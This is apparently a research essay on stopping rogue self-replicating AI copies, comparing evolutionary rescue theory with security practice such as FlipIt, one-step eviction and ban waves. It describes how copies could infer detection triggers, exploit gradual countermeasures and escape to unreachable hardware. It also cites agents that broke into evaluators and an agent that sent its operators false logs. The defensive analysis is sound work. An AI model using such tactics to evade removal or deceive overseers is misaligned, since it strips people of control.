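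The case for low doses has weakened somewhat since Day and Read wrote. Uecker and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Czuppon and colleagues in which the risk of resistance usually peaks near the smallest dose that works. A dose below the peak would then be too small to cure the patient, so the largest tolerable dose is usually the better choice.

The advice to avoid intermediate severity doesn't always hold either. Uecker, Otto and Hermisson found that rescue was least likely at intermediate severity when competition was strong and useful mutants were already common. In their model, a harsher change kills the ordinary type faster without harming the mutant. A slow decline gives new mutants time to arise, a fast one frees existing mutants from competition, and a moderate one does neither well. In Day and Read's model, by contrast, a high enough dose eventually stops the resistant strain too.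 So before choosing a severity, a defender would want to know whether a harsher countermeasure also harms the copies that withstand the mild version, because one that only removes the others faster may do little good.

### Containing a tumor, or striking it twice

Some cancer doctors use adaptive therapy, a treatment based on competitive release. They leave part of the tumor alive so that drug-sensitive cells will crowd out resistant ones. They aim to control the tumor for as long as possible rather than destroy it.

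The best-known trial, at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, tested this in men with advanced prostate cancer. Men could enroll if the drug abiraterone had lowered their PSA, a blood protein that indicates how active the cancer is, by at least half. The doctors then stopped the drug until PSA returned to its pre-treatment level, restarted it until PSA had again fallen by half, and repeated the cycle (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021, *Response to Mistry*).

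The first report, *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, covered 11 patients, whose treatment cycles lasted from three months to more than a year. Scans showed progression in one patient at month 11. Two others had rising PSA at months 21 and 28 but no visible progression. A later review, *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer*, reports that the median time to progression nearly tripled compared with standard treatment, while patients received less than half as much of the drug.

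These results come from few patients, and the trial compared them with men who received the usual treatment instead of randomizing. In 2021 Hitesh Mistry challenged the trial's analysis and reporting, which prompted the reply from Zhang and colleagues. A fuller report, *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, covered 17 patients and compared them with men who had also met the trial's entry requirements and had similar tumor grades and starting PSA levels. That makes the comparison fairer, but a study of 17 patients without random assignment can't establish how large the benefit is.

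Adaptive therapy has not displaced aggressive treatment either. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, a guide for clinicians, says that the maximum tolerated dose is still the recommended standard in many settings and has prolonged many lives. The guide suggests that this dose may be the wrong choice where resistant cells already exist and a cure is out of reach.

A defender facing prepared copies and a large unreachable share would be in much the same position. But adaptive therapy also relies on sensitive cells staying sensitive. A vulnerable copy of an AI system can become resistant by installing a file, so the copies that the defender spares to hold back the resistant ones may soon become resistant too. The doctors in the trial could also track each tumor with a blood test, whereas a defender has no comparable count of rogue copies.

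Two-strike therapy still aims to destroy the tumor. Doctors shrink it with one treatment, then attack the remaining cells with another before it regrows. The approach is supported more by models than by trial results, although the reasoning agrees with Ramsayer and colleagues' finding that small populations are much less likely to survive a lethal dose. Uecker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which flour beetles that had lost genetic diversity in an earlier population crash were less likely to survive a later change.

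Timing is crucial because copies that survive the first countermeasure can multiply before the second. In the earlier case, 1% of 10,000 copies withstand each of two independent countermeasures, so using the second immediately after the first leaves about one copy. If the defender waits a week while the 100 survivors of the first double daily, there will be 12,800 copies, and the second countermeasure will leave about 128.

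Gradual pressure is dangerous when the steps are far enough apart for the target to recover and similar enough that adapting to one helps against the next. The advice against it can't rule out all sequences, because two strikes are also a sequence. Even different steps carry some risk. Uecker and colleagues describe an experiment in which bacterial populations containing mutators became resistant to two antibiotics after exposure to only one.

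### What a designer learns from a survivable measure

Each part of the argument changes when the target can design its own variants. Even bacteria adapt only partly because they are under pressure. Ramsayer and colleagues let some populations diversify for about 100 generations without antibiotic. Between 60% and 80% of these later recovered from a lethal dose, compared with 40% of populations grown from single clones. Many of the useful variants already existed before the antibiotic determined which ones spread.

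A designer can even prepare for a particular threat it expects. The takedown-resistant version of Kimwolf was already running the month before authorities seized the botnet's servers. Such a target can therefore be ready even if defenders avoid gradual pressure.

Gradual pressure does reveal which threat the target needs to answer. Suppose rogue copies of an AI can imagine 20 countermeasures and need three days to design a response to each. Preparing for all 20 in turn would take 60 days, but if the copies saw which countermeasure the defender was using, they would need only three. This advantage disappears if the copies divide the list among themselves, since 20 teams could prepare for every countermeasure in three days without seeing any of them used.

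The number of survivors also matters less than it does for bacteria, because one copy can design a change for all the others. Time still matters, and the design delay helps determine what counts as gradual. If five steps come a week apart, a target with a three-day loop time has time to respond to each one before the next. If all five come in one afternoon, they amount to a single sudden change for that target. Marrec and Bitbol note that even an antibiotic added all at once lowers the fitness of bacteria gradually, so whether a change is abrupt always depends on how fast the target can respond.

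Survivors instead provide information about what triggers removal. Suppose a hosting company is removing every copy that has one particular feature, such as a certain payment method, and there are 16 possible features. If ten copies each have a random half of those features, and the survivors know which features every lost copy had, they can identify the right one about 98% of the time by comparing the ten outcomes. If a measure removed all ten copies, whatever their features, even copies elsewhere would learn nothing about what triggered it.

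The defender can make the pattern harder to detect by delaying some removals or sparing some copies that have the feature, but both lower the removal rate. The calculation also assumes a single, consistent trigger. Real detection systems often combine many weak signals, so the copies would need more examples and might still misidentify what triggers removal.

There is some evidence that AI agents use information in this way. In Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did so to learn how their evaluators scored them. Neither group was adapting to a defender trying to remove it.

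The third part of the argument, that small steps open otherwise closed routes, holds for *E. coli* because every intermediate form has to survive in the real environment. A bacterium with only the first of Lindsey's two mutations dies at the full dose, so its lineage never acquires the second. An AI system could deliberately make both changes in a test environment in one afternoon and release only the finished version. If each change instead arose by accident in one copy in 100,000 per day, 10,000 copies would together produce one with both changes at once about every 2,700 years.

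Designers still benefit from intermediate steps when a problem is too hard to solve in one go. The earlier countermeasure, which a skilled person would need 160 hours to get around, would defeat most attempts by today's models. But if the defender introduces it in eight stages that each take 20 hours to get around, every stage is within the 27-hour horizon of the best public models, and copies that survive a failed attempt can try again.

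This version of the argument is weaker than the biological one, because a capable system may be able to break the problem into steps on its own. But some problems are hard to break up without knowing whether a partial solution works. When copies can survive a defensive measure, each stage that one gets past confirms that its partial solution works.

### Is every survivable measure a free trial?

Someone who accepts all these differences could still defend the original advice. Even if a designer can prepare in advance and skip intermediate steps, it can't be sure that its preparations work until it tests them against the real defense. Any measure that it can see and survive provides such a test, so the defender should avoid those measures.

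The argument that gradual pressure invites adaptation is persuasive for a countermeasure whose value depends on secrecy. If investigators have found an unexpected way to trace rogue copies, using it to remove a few hundred of them could give away the method. The argument is much weaker for measures that are easy to guess, such as closing accounts. An AI system could also learn what gets an account closed by opening one itself, whether or not the defender is running a campaign.

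The trial also has drawbacks for the target, which loses copies and may expose others when they change their behavior in response. If a sweep makes hundreds of accounts switch to the same new payment service within a day, investigators can learn which accounts belong together. They learn this only if they are watching closely, and many of the takedowns in the malware record ended without anyone checking what had survived.

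The replication experiments of 2026 cannot show how these gains compare because their obstacles never changed. Lindsey's design would suit this question. Researchers could release AI agents in an isolated network like the one in Toronto and introduce the same final set of defenses at once, halfway through or step by step. Another group could face the full defenses after only being told about them. Comparing that group with the step-by-step one would show how much the agents gain from practice beyond what they gain from advance warning.

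### The cost of holding back

Fear of teaching the opponent can also lead defenders to postpone measures that would have helped. Suppose there are 1,000 rogue copies, doubling every three days, and the defender needs two weeks to prepare a decisive strike. A partial measure available now would halve their growth rate, so that they double every six days. The copies might find a way around it within one three-day loop.

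Suppose also that each copy has a one in 100,000 chance per day of reaching hardware that the strike cannot affect. The table compares the choices, and its two columns of halving times show how fast the final strike must remove copies to meet the delay bound. The first column applies if the copies still need three days to respond to the strike, and the second applies if the partial measure taught them enough to respond in two.

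| Choice | Copies after two weeks | Halving time, three-day loop | Halving time, two-day loop | Chance that no copy is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the strike | 25,400 | 4.9 hours | does not apply | 35% |
| Partial measure, beaten after three days | 18,000 | 5.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 47% |
| Partial measure that keeps working | 5,000 | 5.9 hours | 3.9 hours | 70% |

The partial measure reduces the number of copies, which makes the final strike only slightly easier. If it also shortens the design loop by even a day, it makes the strike much harder overall. This supports the warning against gradual pressure, provided that the two measures are similar enough for the copies to learn about the final strike from the partial measure.

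The last column shows an advantage to acting early. Every day that a copy runs is another chance for it to reach a private machine or an uncooperative country, and no later strike, however fast, can undo that. Even the measure that fails after three days raises the odds that all copies stay within reach from about one in three to almost one in two. If harm is proportional to the number of copies running, the measure also reduces the harm they do in the meantime by nearly 30%.

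These inputs are invented. A higher chance of escape would strengthen the case for early action until some copies were almost certain to get away. The comparison still gives defenders a reason to judge each partial measure by what it would reveal about the main strike. Closing accounts that rogue copies opened with stolen credit cards reveals almost nothing, because any fraud department would do the same. Leaving those accounts open for two weeks gives the copies free computing time to find somewhere safer.

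## How security practice reasons about an intelligent opponent

People who defend computer networks already judge a measure by what it would reveal to an opponent. They use an adversarial framing, treating the threat as someone who observes, anticipates and chooses. Rescue theory has no such opponent, since bacteria don't hold back their best mutations for strategic reasons. The adversarial framing has no central formula like the one for the critical rate. It consists of working assumptions, some models from game theory and much practical advice, some of it conflicting.

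### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the equipment, as long as the key stays secret. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened this to the assumption that "the enemy knows the system." An army can change a key overnight, but a new cipher takes years to design and issue, and by then many people have handled the old one. The part that must stay secret should therefore be small and quick to replace.

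By this rule, a defender would assume that rogue copies know how hosting companies detect fraud and how responders clean a network. Much of this is public. For example, *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out standard procedures for civilian federal agencies. Anyone can download it, and the training data of large language models probably includes it. The defender can still hope to hide details, such as the combination of signals that triggers removal this week. Hiding them is worthwhile because it lengthens the design delay. But a plan that works only while those details stay secret is fragile, because the defender may not notice a leak.

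In *FlipIt* (2013), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues go further than Kerckhoffs. They expect attackers to steal even the keys, more than once, and advise designers to plan for "repeated total compromise." A defender who accepts this spends less effort on keeping the opponent out forever and more on recovering quickly.

The same assumption applies to testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) found that AI defenses that held up against fixed attacks often failed against attackers who adapted to them. A defender who measures the removal rate k on copies that never respond will probably overestimate it.

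### Goals, abilities and access

An enemy who knows the system still can't do everything, so defenders use threat modeling to work out what a particular opponent wants, what it can do and what it already has access to. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current guide from the US standards agency NIST, suggests using it to find the routes into and through an organization's systems. CISA's playbooks divide an intruder's conduct into tactics (why), techniques (what) and procedures (exactly how), so that responders can guess the next move.

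The 2026 replication experiments provide enough detail to sketch a threat model for two kinds of rogue copy, though its entries are estimates, not findings.

| | Copies on rented GPU servers | Copies on hijacked TV boxes |
|---|---|---|
| What they need | An account and a way to pay for it | Unrepaired devices and a link between them |
| What they can do | Rewrite their own software in minutes to days | Little redesign, because reasoning is so slow |
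| What they have access to | The provider's network and the open internet | Home networks that nobody watches |
| Likely response to a block | Open an account with another company | Carry on, and wait for a fix from a faster copy |

A fraud check at a hosting company would affect only the first group, and repairing TV boxes would affect only the second.

Threat modeling also helps a defender choose what to detect. CISA notes that addresses and domain names soon lose their value as signs of an intruder, because the intruder can replace them mid-campaign. Patterns of behavior are harder to detect but remain useful for longer. A copy can change its address in minutes but can't easily do without a computer, so detection based on that need should face a longer design delay.

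The opponent's goal is the weakest part of a threat model for AI. Investigators of ordinary cybercrime can usually assume the criminal wants money, though nobody learned what Conficker's author wanted. With AI, the goal itself is disputed, and Boudry disagrees with the PNAS paper about whether AI systems would try to survive at all. Defenders can avoid part of this problem by planning around what a copy of an AI system needs, because it needs hardware and electricity whatever it wants. But its goal still affects how it responds to being blocked. A copy trying to finish a task may give up a server that a copy trying to survive would try to keep.

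### Why an attacker is not a chance event

Analysts who study earthquakes or engine failures multiply the probability of an event by the damage it would do, then protect the places where the product is largest. Several methods for protecting US infrastructure against terrorists used a similar formula, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, in which "threat" is the probability of an attack. But an attacker, unlike an earthquake, may look for unprotected targets, and Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that such methods can misdirect a defender's resources.

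Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out the best way to divide a limited budget against chance and against a strategist. A defender facing chance should concentrate on the sites where protection achieves the most, while one facing a strategist should spread the money to reduce the damage at whichever sites are most vulnerable. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

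An invented example shows why the two answers differ. Suppose rogue copies rent servers from one of two hosting companies, and 70% of past cases were at the first. An unguarded company would lose 100 servers to them if they chose it. A team of fraud investigators could cut that loss to 40 at one company by working only there, or to 70 at either company by dividing its time equally.

| Use of the team | Expected loss if copies choose as they did before | Loss if copies pick the weaker company |
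|---|---|---|
| No team | 100 | 100 |
| Whole team at the likelier company | 58 | 100 |
| Team divided equally | 70 | 70 |

Guarding the company more likely to be attacked is the better choice only if the copies behave as they did before. If they first check which company is guarded, they attack the other one. Acting on the 70% estimate, which was accurate when the team calculated it, then makes it wrong, and the team moves the attack without reducing it.

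The defender could also reduce the average loss to 70 by tossing a coin to choose one company, sending the whole team there, and keeping the choice secret. If the copies can find out where the team went, the loss returns to 100.

Cox suggests a two-level model instead. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then chooses the defense that leaves the attacker with the least attractive response. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox describing such models as practical tools for antiterrorism. For the two hosting companies, this method leads to dividing the team.

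Hiding defenses isn't always enough, because an attacker can investigate the target. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker with two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Plan B seems the obvious one to guard against.

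But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. In 40% of cases it wouldn't, and the attacker turns to A. Guarding against B alone then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Guarding against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, where the second term covers the cases in which the attacker switches to A and succeeds. So a defender who can't tell what the attacker has learned still needs to know what the attacker could learn.

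The advantage is only about 7%, and it depends on how much the attacker learns from the research. If the attacker couldn't learn enough to change plans, guarding against B alone would be the better choice, and dividing the defense would save only 480,000. Better information can also make the attacker less dangerous, because an attacker who can test both plans will find in 28% of cases that neither works, and may not attack.

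Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who held that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorism as for natural hazards. That view of probability is defensible, and Brown and Cox accept that a decision tree or game tree could include what the attacker might learn. They object to a probability that stays fixed while the defender chooses how to respond. In their example, an attacker reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker picks the third, avoiding the two that the defender is probably ready for and the two that probably won't work, so any ranking is wrong once the attacker has seen it.

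This argument also might not apply to a population of AI copies, because they may not have to choose a single target. Brown and Cox's attacker can make only one attack. If copies go to both hosting companies at once, the total loss is 140 servers whether or not the defender divides the team. Against an opponent that tries everything, the defender might as well put the team where it works best, which is the old advice for chance events. The case for spreading defenses is strongest when the opponent can make only a few attacks and can see where to aim them.

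### FlipIt and the share of control

Both arguments concern where to defend, while FlipIt, a game by van Dijk and colleagues, concerns how often to do so. A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a computer or a password. Either can take control of it at any time by making a move, which has a cost, and keeps control until the other moves. Players can't see each other's moves and learn who held the resource only by moving themselves, so a defender may reinstall a computer that nobody had broken into, or leave a compromised one alone for weeks.

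In the simplest version both sides move at regular intervals, and neither knows where the other is in its cycle. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, then

attacker's share of the time = defender's interval / (2 × attacker's interval)

If the defender moves every day and the attacker every four days, the attacker holds the resource 1 / (2 × 4), or 12.5%, of the time, and the defender holds it the other 87.5%. The attacker moves at a random point in the defender's day, so on average the defender takes the resource back half a day later, and half a day out of four is one-eighth. If the two exchanged speeds, the defender would hold the resource only 12.5% of the time.

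The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An attacker who discovers the defender's schedule can strike just after each cleanup instead of at a random moment. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that a defender can prevent this by drawing the intervals between cleanups from an exponential distribution, so that knowing the time since the last cleanup doesn't help the attacker predict the next. The table applies their formulas to a defender who cleans up once a day on average.

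| Defender's timing | Attacker's timing | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Every four days, at a random point | 12.5% |
| Regular | Every four days, just after a cleanup | 25% |
| Regular | Every day, just after a cleanup | Nearly 100% |
| Unpredictable | Every four days | 24.5% |
| Unpredictable | Every day | 63% |

Moving unpredictably doubles the share that an ignorant, slow attacker gets, but it protects the defender against the much worse case in the third row. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues improved the defender's results further by adding a fixed wait after each move before the random interval began. A rogue copy might learn the schedule just by noticing when its stolen password stops working. A player could also learn when to move by trial and error, and *QFlip* (2019) builds such a player using reinforcement learning.

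FlipIt also has a threshold, which is set by costs. Suppose an attack costs the attacker the value of half a day of control, and a cleanup costs the defender the value of an eighth of a day. In the regular game, the two sides would then settle on a cleanup every day and an attack every four days, because neither could gain by changing its own schedule. The attacker just breaks even. If the defender cleans slightly more often than once a day, every attack costs more than it brings in, and the attacker's best choice is to stop. To deter an attacker who knows the schedule, the defender has to clean more than twice a day.

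Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that moving fast is a good defense if each move takes few resources. They recommend virtual machines, which a company can easily rebuild from a clean copy. They also find that frequent monitoring helps, since any information about the opponent's timing lets a player use its moves better.

A defender can do well in FlipIt without driving the attacker to extinction. Suppose an attacker plays the daily-versus-four-day game separately on ten machines. It holds each machine only 12.5% of the time but at least one of them about 74% of the time, and a population of copies needs only one machine to survive. An attacker who stops playing can also return when the defender cuts the budget for cleaning.

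The threshold also assumes that the attacker weighs the resources an attack uses against its benefits, as a business would. A copy that needs the machine to keep running may value an hour of control so highly that those resources matter little by comparison, and the defender then has to clean faster. The players can learn each other's timing, but the defender's cleanup always works and the attacker's methods never change. Van Dijk and colleagues mention possible extensions in which moves sometimes fail, or in which a patch stops a known attack but can't undo one that uses an unknown flaw. Modeling an opponent with a design loop would require an extension of that kind, in which a cleanup that works reliably today may fail next week.

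### Evicting an intruder in one step

Responders to real break-ins worry more about revealing what they know. In a joint advisory in September 2020, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States told responders to collect evidence first, then choose measures that don't alert the intruder. The advisory is known in the US as AA20-245A, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020) reproduces it in full.

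Several of the "common mistakes" the agencies list are steps a conscientious administrator would want to take immediately. Blocking the intruder's servers achieves little because new ones are cheap, and it stops the defender from watching the old ones. The agencies compare blocking one address at a time to whack-a-mole. Resetting a stolen password too early fails because the intruder probably has other credentials and can create more. An intruder who notices these steps may also hide better or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware.

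CISA's playbooks apply the same reasoning to small matters. Responders should call the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them, and shouldn't submit the intruder's malware to a public analysis service, where its author might see it. Before removing anything, they should account for every way the intruder could get back in. Skilled teams can also study the intruder's methods by steering it into a decoy system.

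The advisory's advice is still current, although the alert announcing it (CISA, 2020) is now in an archive of possibly outdated material. In August 2025, the US NSA and its partners told organizations hunting for Chinese state-sponsored hackers to understand all of the hackers' access before taking any visible action. A month earlier, CISA had released its *Eviction Strategies Tool*, which matches an intruder's known techniques with a plan for removing the intruder. The tool distinguishes "eradication," which removes technical traces, from "eviction," which treats the intruder as someone who will try to return. Jermaine Roebuck of CISA told MeriTalk that organizations had struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in the right order.

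An invented case shows why defenders would close every entry point in a single step. Suppose an intruder has six ways into a network and defenders find one every two days. If they close each as they find it, and the intruder needs two days to open another, there will always be about six. If they wait twelve days and close all six together, the intruder is out. But this fails if they miss even one, which is the same problem as the unreachable share discussed earlier. If defenders have a 90% chance of finding each entry point, they have only a 53% chance of finding all six. For a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need a chance above 99% of finding each one.

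Evidence that evicting intruders in one step works better comes mostly from responders' experience, and no published trial compares it with piecemeal removal. In one public case, from November 2014, Russian hackers were inside the US State Department's unclassified email system. According to *The Washington Post*, whenever defenders cut the link between the malware and its controllers, the hackers set up a new one. Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, compared the fight to hand-to-hand combat. The case supports the warning that an alert opponent responds quickly, here within hours. But the defenders still won after about a day without the advantage of surprise, helped by an allied intelligence agency that had access to the hackers' own computers. Good information about the opponent may have mattered as much as the order of the steps.

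Following this advice doesn't remove the risks of waiting. CISA tells responders to weigh the risk of leaving an intruder in place while they investigate, and says that ransomware calls for a different approach from a stealthy intruder. A spy who has been reading email for a year will do limited extra harm in another two weeks. A population of AI copies is more like ransomware than a spy in that it would keep multiplying. The owner of a network also has logs of what happens on it, but nobody has logs for the whole internet.

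### Delaying bans to hide what was detected

Companies that run online games also use delay to hide what they know. When they detect cheating software, they often wait days or weeks and then ban many of its users together, which players call a ban wave. Defenders planning an eviction hide their knowledge until they act, but game companies want to hide how they detected the software even after the bans, because the cheat's developer will be back with a new version.

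Suppose the developer releases a new version every week. If the company bans players on the day it detects them, the developer knows which version failed and can look for the change that exposed it. If the company waits a random period of up to eight weeks, any of the last eight versions could have caused the ban. The developer has to investigate all of them or discard work that was never detected. The delay therefore makes diagnosis take longer, and diagnosis is probably the slowest part of the design loop for an opponent that can write code in minutes.

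How well this works is harder to judge, because companies publish the number of accounts they ban more readily than the time cheat developers take to recover. In May 2015 Blizzard suspended more than 100,000 *World of Warcraft* accounts for using programs that automate play. The developer of the best-known program, Honorbuddy, withdrew it only in 2017, after losing in court. The suspensions hurt Honorbuddy's customers, but legal action against its developer seems to have been what stopped it, and that option would not exist against rogue AI copies with no company to sue.

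Unlike cheaters, AI copies can also multiply while the defender waits. With a doubling time of three days, a one-week delay would leave five times as many copies to remove. A shorter delay might still be worthwhile. Waiting a random period of up to two days would let the population grow by at most 60% and could hide which of several recent actions led to detection. If the copies under observation couldn't spread to new hardware, the delay also wouldn't increase the unreachable share. This suggests delaying removal only for copies that the defender has already contained.

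### Keeping up constant pressure

The US military's Cyber Command has followed a nearly opposite doctrine since 2018. Under "persistent engagement," it operates continually against foreign hackers, often in networks outside the United States, instead of waiting for an attack. It disrupts their servers and exposes their tools, expecting that opponents who are always repairing something will have less time to prepare and carry out attacks.

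The doctrine is consistent with van Dijk and colleagues' finding that a fast enough defender can make attacking unprofitable. But they also observe that defenders hide their knowledge of an intruder to stop it from changing strategy, which supports the other side. Their finding requires the defender's moves to take far fewer resources than the attacker's. Rebuilding a virtual machine meets that condition, but it is less obvious that an operation needing months of intelligence work does, when the group it targets can rent a new server in an afternoon.

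Constant pressure could also slow a design loop directly. Suppose a redesign takes three days on the population's only good GPU, and each disruption takes a day of the same GPU's time to repair. With one disruption every two days, half of the GPU's time goes to repairs and the redesign takes six days. With one disruption a day, repairs take all of its time and the copies never finish the redesign. This works only while good hardware is scarce, because a second GPU could handle the repairs while the first does the design.

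But a disruption, like any measure the target survives, also gives the target information. Pressure therefore lengthens the design delay by keeping the target busy but shortens it by informing the target, and the net result depends on which effect is larger. The doctrine best suits disruptions that the opponent already understands, such as seizing rented servers.

The public record suggests that this pressure can delay an opponent. On the day of the US midterm elections in November 2018, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran influence campaigns. In the autumn of 2020, around the time of the companies' takedown, it sent TrickBot's infected machines a false configuration file that cut them off from their controllers. Officials reportedly hoped to distract the operators until the presidential election was over. The operators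 spent four weeks rebuilding, a period that included election day, so the operation succeeded by that standard, though nobody has shown that they were planning to attack the election.

Whether pressure has a lasting effect is much less clear. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, pointed out in 2019 that the doctrine assumes opponents will tire, when they might instead attack more, and he called for ways to measure which happens. Most of the relevant evidence is secret. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, an advisory published in August 2025 through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), predicts that the hackers will keep adapting as their targets add protections. That gives little sign that seven years of the doctrine have tired them, but it can't show how active they would have been without it.

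The biological argument against gradual pressure would apply to persistent engagement only if the aim were to eliminate the opponent. Cyber Command has never expected to remove Russia's or China's hackers from the internet, so it isn't planning a decisive final operation that smaller ones could undermine. A company cleaning its own network can in principle reach every machine it owns, so if it acts too early, it loses a real chance to remove the intruder.

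## Choosing countermeasures: where the two ways of reasoning agree and differ

The table compares the two ways of reasoning on five countermeasures, all aimed at the population from the earlier examples, 10,000 rogue copies that have a three-day design loop and double every three days if nobody stops them. The second column applies critical-rate reasoning as a biologist would apply it to bacteria, before allowing for design.

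| Measure | Advice from critical-rate reasoning | Advice from the adversarial framing |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, simultaneous removal of all known copies | Do it, because variants have no time to arise | Do it, because the copies can't prepare, but look for unknown copies first |
| Public patch spread over weeks | Avoid it or speed it up, because the copies get many chances to adapt | Release it, because the copies may find the flaw anyway, and protect exposed machines first |
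| Strong shutdown announced in advance | Do it, because it is abrupt and severe | Keep the date secret, because the copies will move or hide |
| Fast measure that misses a fifth of the copies | Do it, because fewer copies produce fewer variants | Wait for a way to reach the rest, unless harm is growing quickly |
| Slow measure that the target cannot detect | Avoid it, because a slow decline leaves time for rescue | Do it for as long as it stays hidden |

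The secret removal is a good choice in both columns, under critical-rate reasoning because it saves time and under the adversarial framing because it is a surprise. If the same removal took a month and stayed secret, only the adversarial framing would still support it. Under either way of reasoning, it is a problem that the removal covers only known copies. If defenders have overlooked 2% of the copies, 200 survive, and they grow back to 10,000 in 17 days.

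A patch that takes three weeks gives these copies time for seven design loops, so it looks poor by critical-rate reasoning. But a patch mostly reduces the number of machines the copies could spread to, and finding a new flaw may be much harder than changing how a copy pays for its server. A security team would worry more about the first days after publication, when the patch has revealed the flaw but most machines still have it.

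The two ways of reasoning disagree most about the announced shutdown. The rescue formula has no term for a warning, since bacteria can't use one. The delay bound partly corrects this, since with three days' notice these copies could have a variant ready when the shutdown starts. But they may not need a variant. In an earlier example, each copy had a one in 100,000 chance per day of reaching hardware beyond the defender's control. If a warning made the copies try hard enough to raise that chance a hundredfold, about 30 of the 10,000 would escape in three days, and the shutdown would not affect them, however severe it was.

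Defenders may still have to give notice, for example so that hospitals can prepare for a network failure. They can also gain from publicizing what they can do. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that credible containment measures would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover by making it less sure of success. This gives defenders a reason to announce that they can shut a system down while keeping the date secret.

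The measure that misses a fifth of the copies leaves 2,000, which regrow to 10,000 in a week. Six sweeps in quick succession would leave less than one copy on average if each missed a random fifth, but never fewer than 2,000 if they all missed the same copies. An intelligent opponent makes the second outcome more likely, since the copies that escape are probably the ones that hid on purpose. A second sweep would show whether the misses are random. Even if the copies regrow, having fewer of them for a week means less damage, which may be reason enough to act.

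By the earlier figures, accidental variants rescue the population 39% of the time under a slow, hidden measure with a net removal rate of 0.1 a day. A visible measure ten times as fast cuts that to 5%, but it also starts the design loop, and about 500 copies are left when the designed variant arrives three days later. If that variant works, the population survives. The slow measure is therefore the better choice here, provided it stays hidden.

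The removals would have to stay secret for about 92 days. If the copies had a 1% chance per day of working out what was happening, the secret would last that long only 40% of the time. Copies can also count their losses without knowing the cause, so the removals would need to look like ordinary failures. If the copies found out halfway through, the earlier removals would still help. About 100 copies would remain, and a fast strike could meet the delay bound by halving them every 10.8 hours instead of every 5.4.

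### A few providers or many household devices

A rogue system that depends on three cloud companies is a good target for a secret, simultaneous removal. If all three close its accounts in the same hour, the share of copies that defenders can't reach could be close to zero. Three companies are also much easier to coordinate than the 110 registry operators involved in the response to Conficker. If one refuses, though, a third of the copies may survive.

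Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe a harder version in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-center space, where the model's developer has no control over it. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates extra credentials under the firm's own billing account and sends the firm false logs. Its hardware can be identified, but the people best placed to switch it off have no reason to think they should.

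Colgan and colleagues add that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown. The delay bound follows the same logic, but for redesigning instead of moving. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests against easy targets, so a provider that responds in ten minutes might stop the agent in time, but one that takes a day probably wouldn't.

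Gruetzemacher calls the period just after an escape the "self-exfiltration window." During this period, the system is capable and independent, but it still relies on identifiable computers and has no backups elsewhere. Fast countermeasures are most useful then. The system may later spread to consumer devices, so a single incident can progress from dependence on providers to a scattered population.

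A defender against small open-weight models on household devices has no accounts to close and no realistic way to reach every copy at once. Speed also matters less, because Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double. If it doubled every five days, the population would shrink as long as the average infection lasted less than about seven days. This is a spreading threshold like the one Kephart and White found for computer viruses. Few people would clean a TV box within a week, so meeting the threshold would require manufacturers to push updates or internet providers to cut off infected devices.

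A slow patch is a weak choice against copies on fast servers, but it is one of the better tools against copies on household devices. A model on a TV box also redesigns itself slowly, unless faster copies do the work for it. A defender facing both kinds could secretly remove the copies on fast servers in one strike, then patch the household devices over the following weeks.

Defenders who can't remove every copy may target the most harmful ones, as governments do in the fictional *Rogue Replication Timeline*. That would reduce the damage, but it would also select for copies that stay quiet. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the quiet copies are harmless or are waiting to do harm later, which defenders would find hard to tell from outside.

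### What fast, strong action costs

Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of which are rogue copies. Its detector finds 95 of them and wrongly flags one innocent customer in 1,000. If the company closes every flagged account at once, it removes 95 copies and about 1,000 innocent customers. A more sensitive setting might find 99 copies but wrongly flag one innocent customer in 100. Removing four more copies would mean closing about 9,000 more innocent accounts. Employees could avoid most of these mistakes by checking each flagged account first, but that takes time.

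A wide countermeasure can also cause accidental damage. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, notes that a cybersecurity company's faulty update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Software companies usually guard against this by releasing an update to a small group first. Against rogue copies, that precaution is a form of gradual pressure, because the copies can learn about the update from the first group of machines before it reaches the rest.

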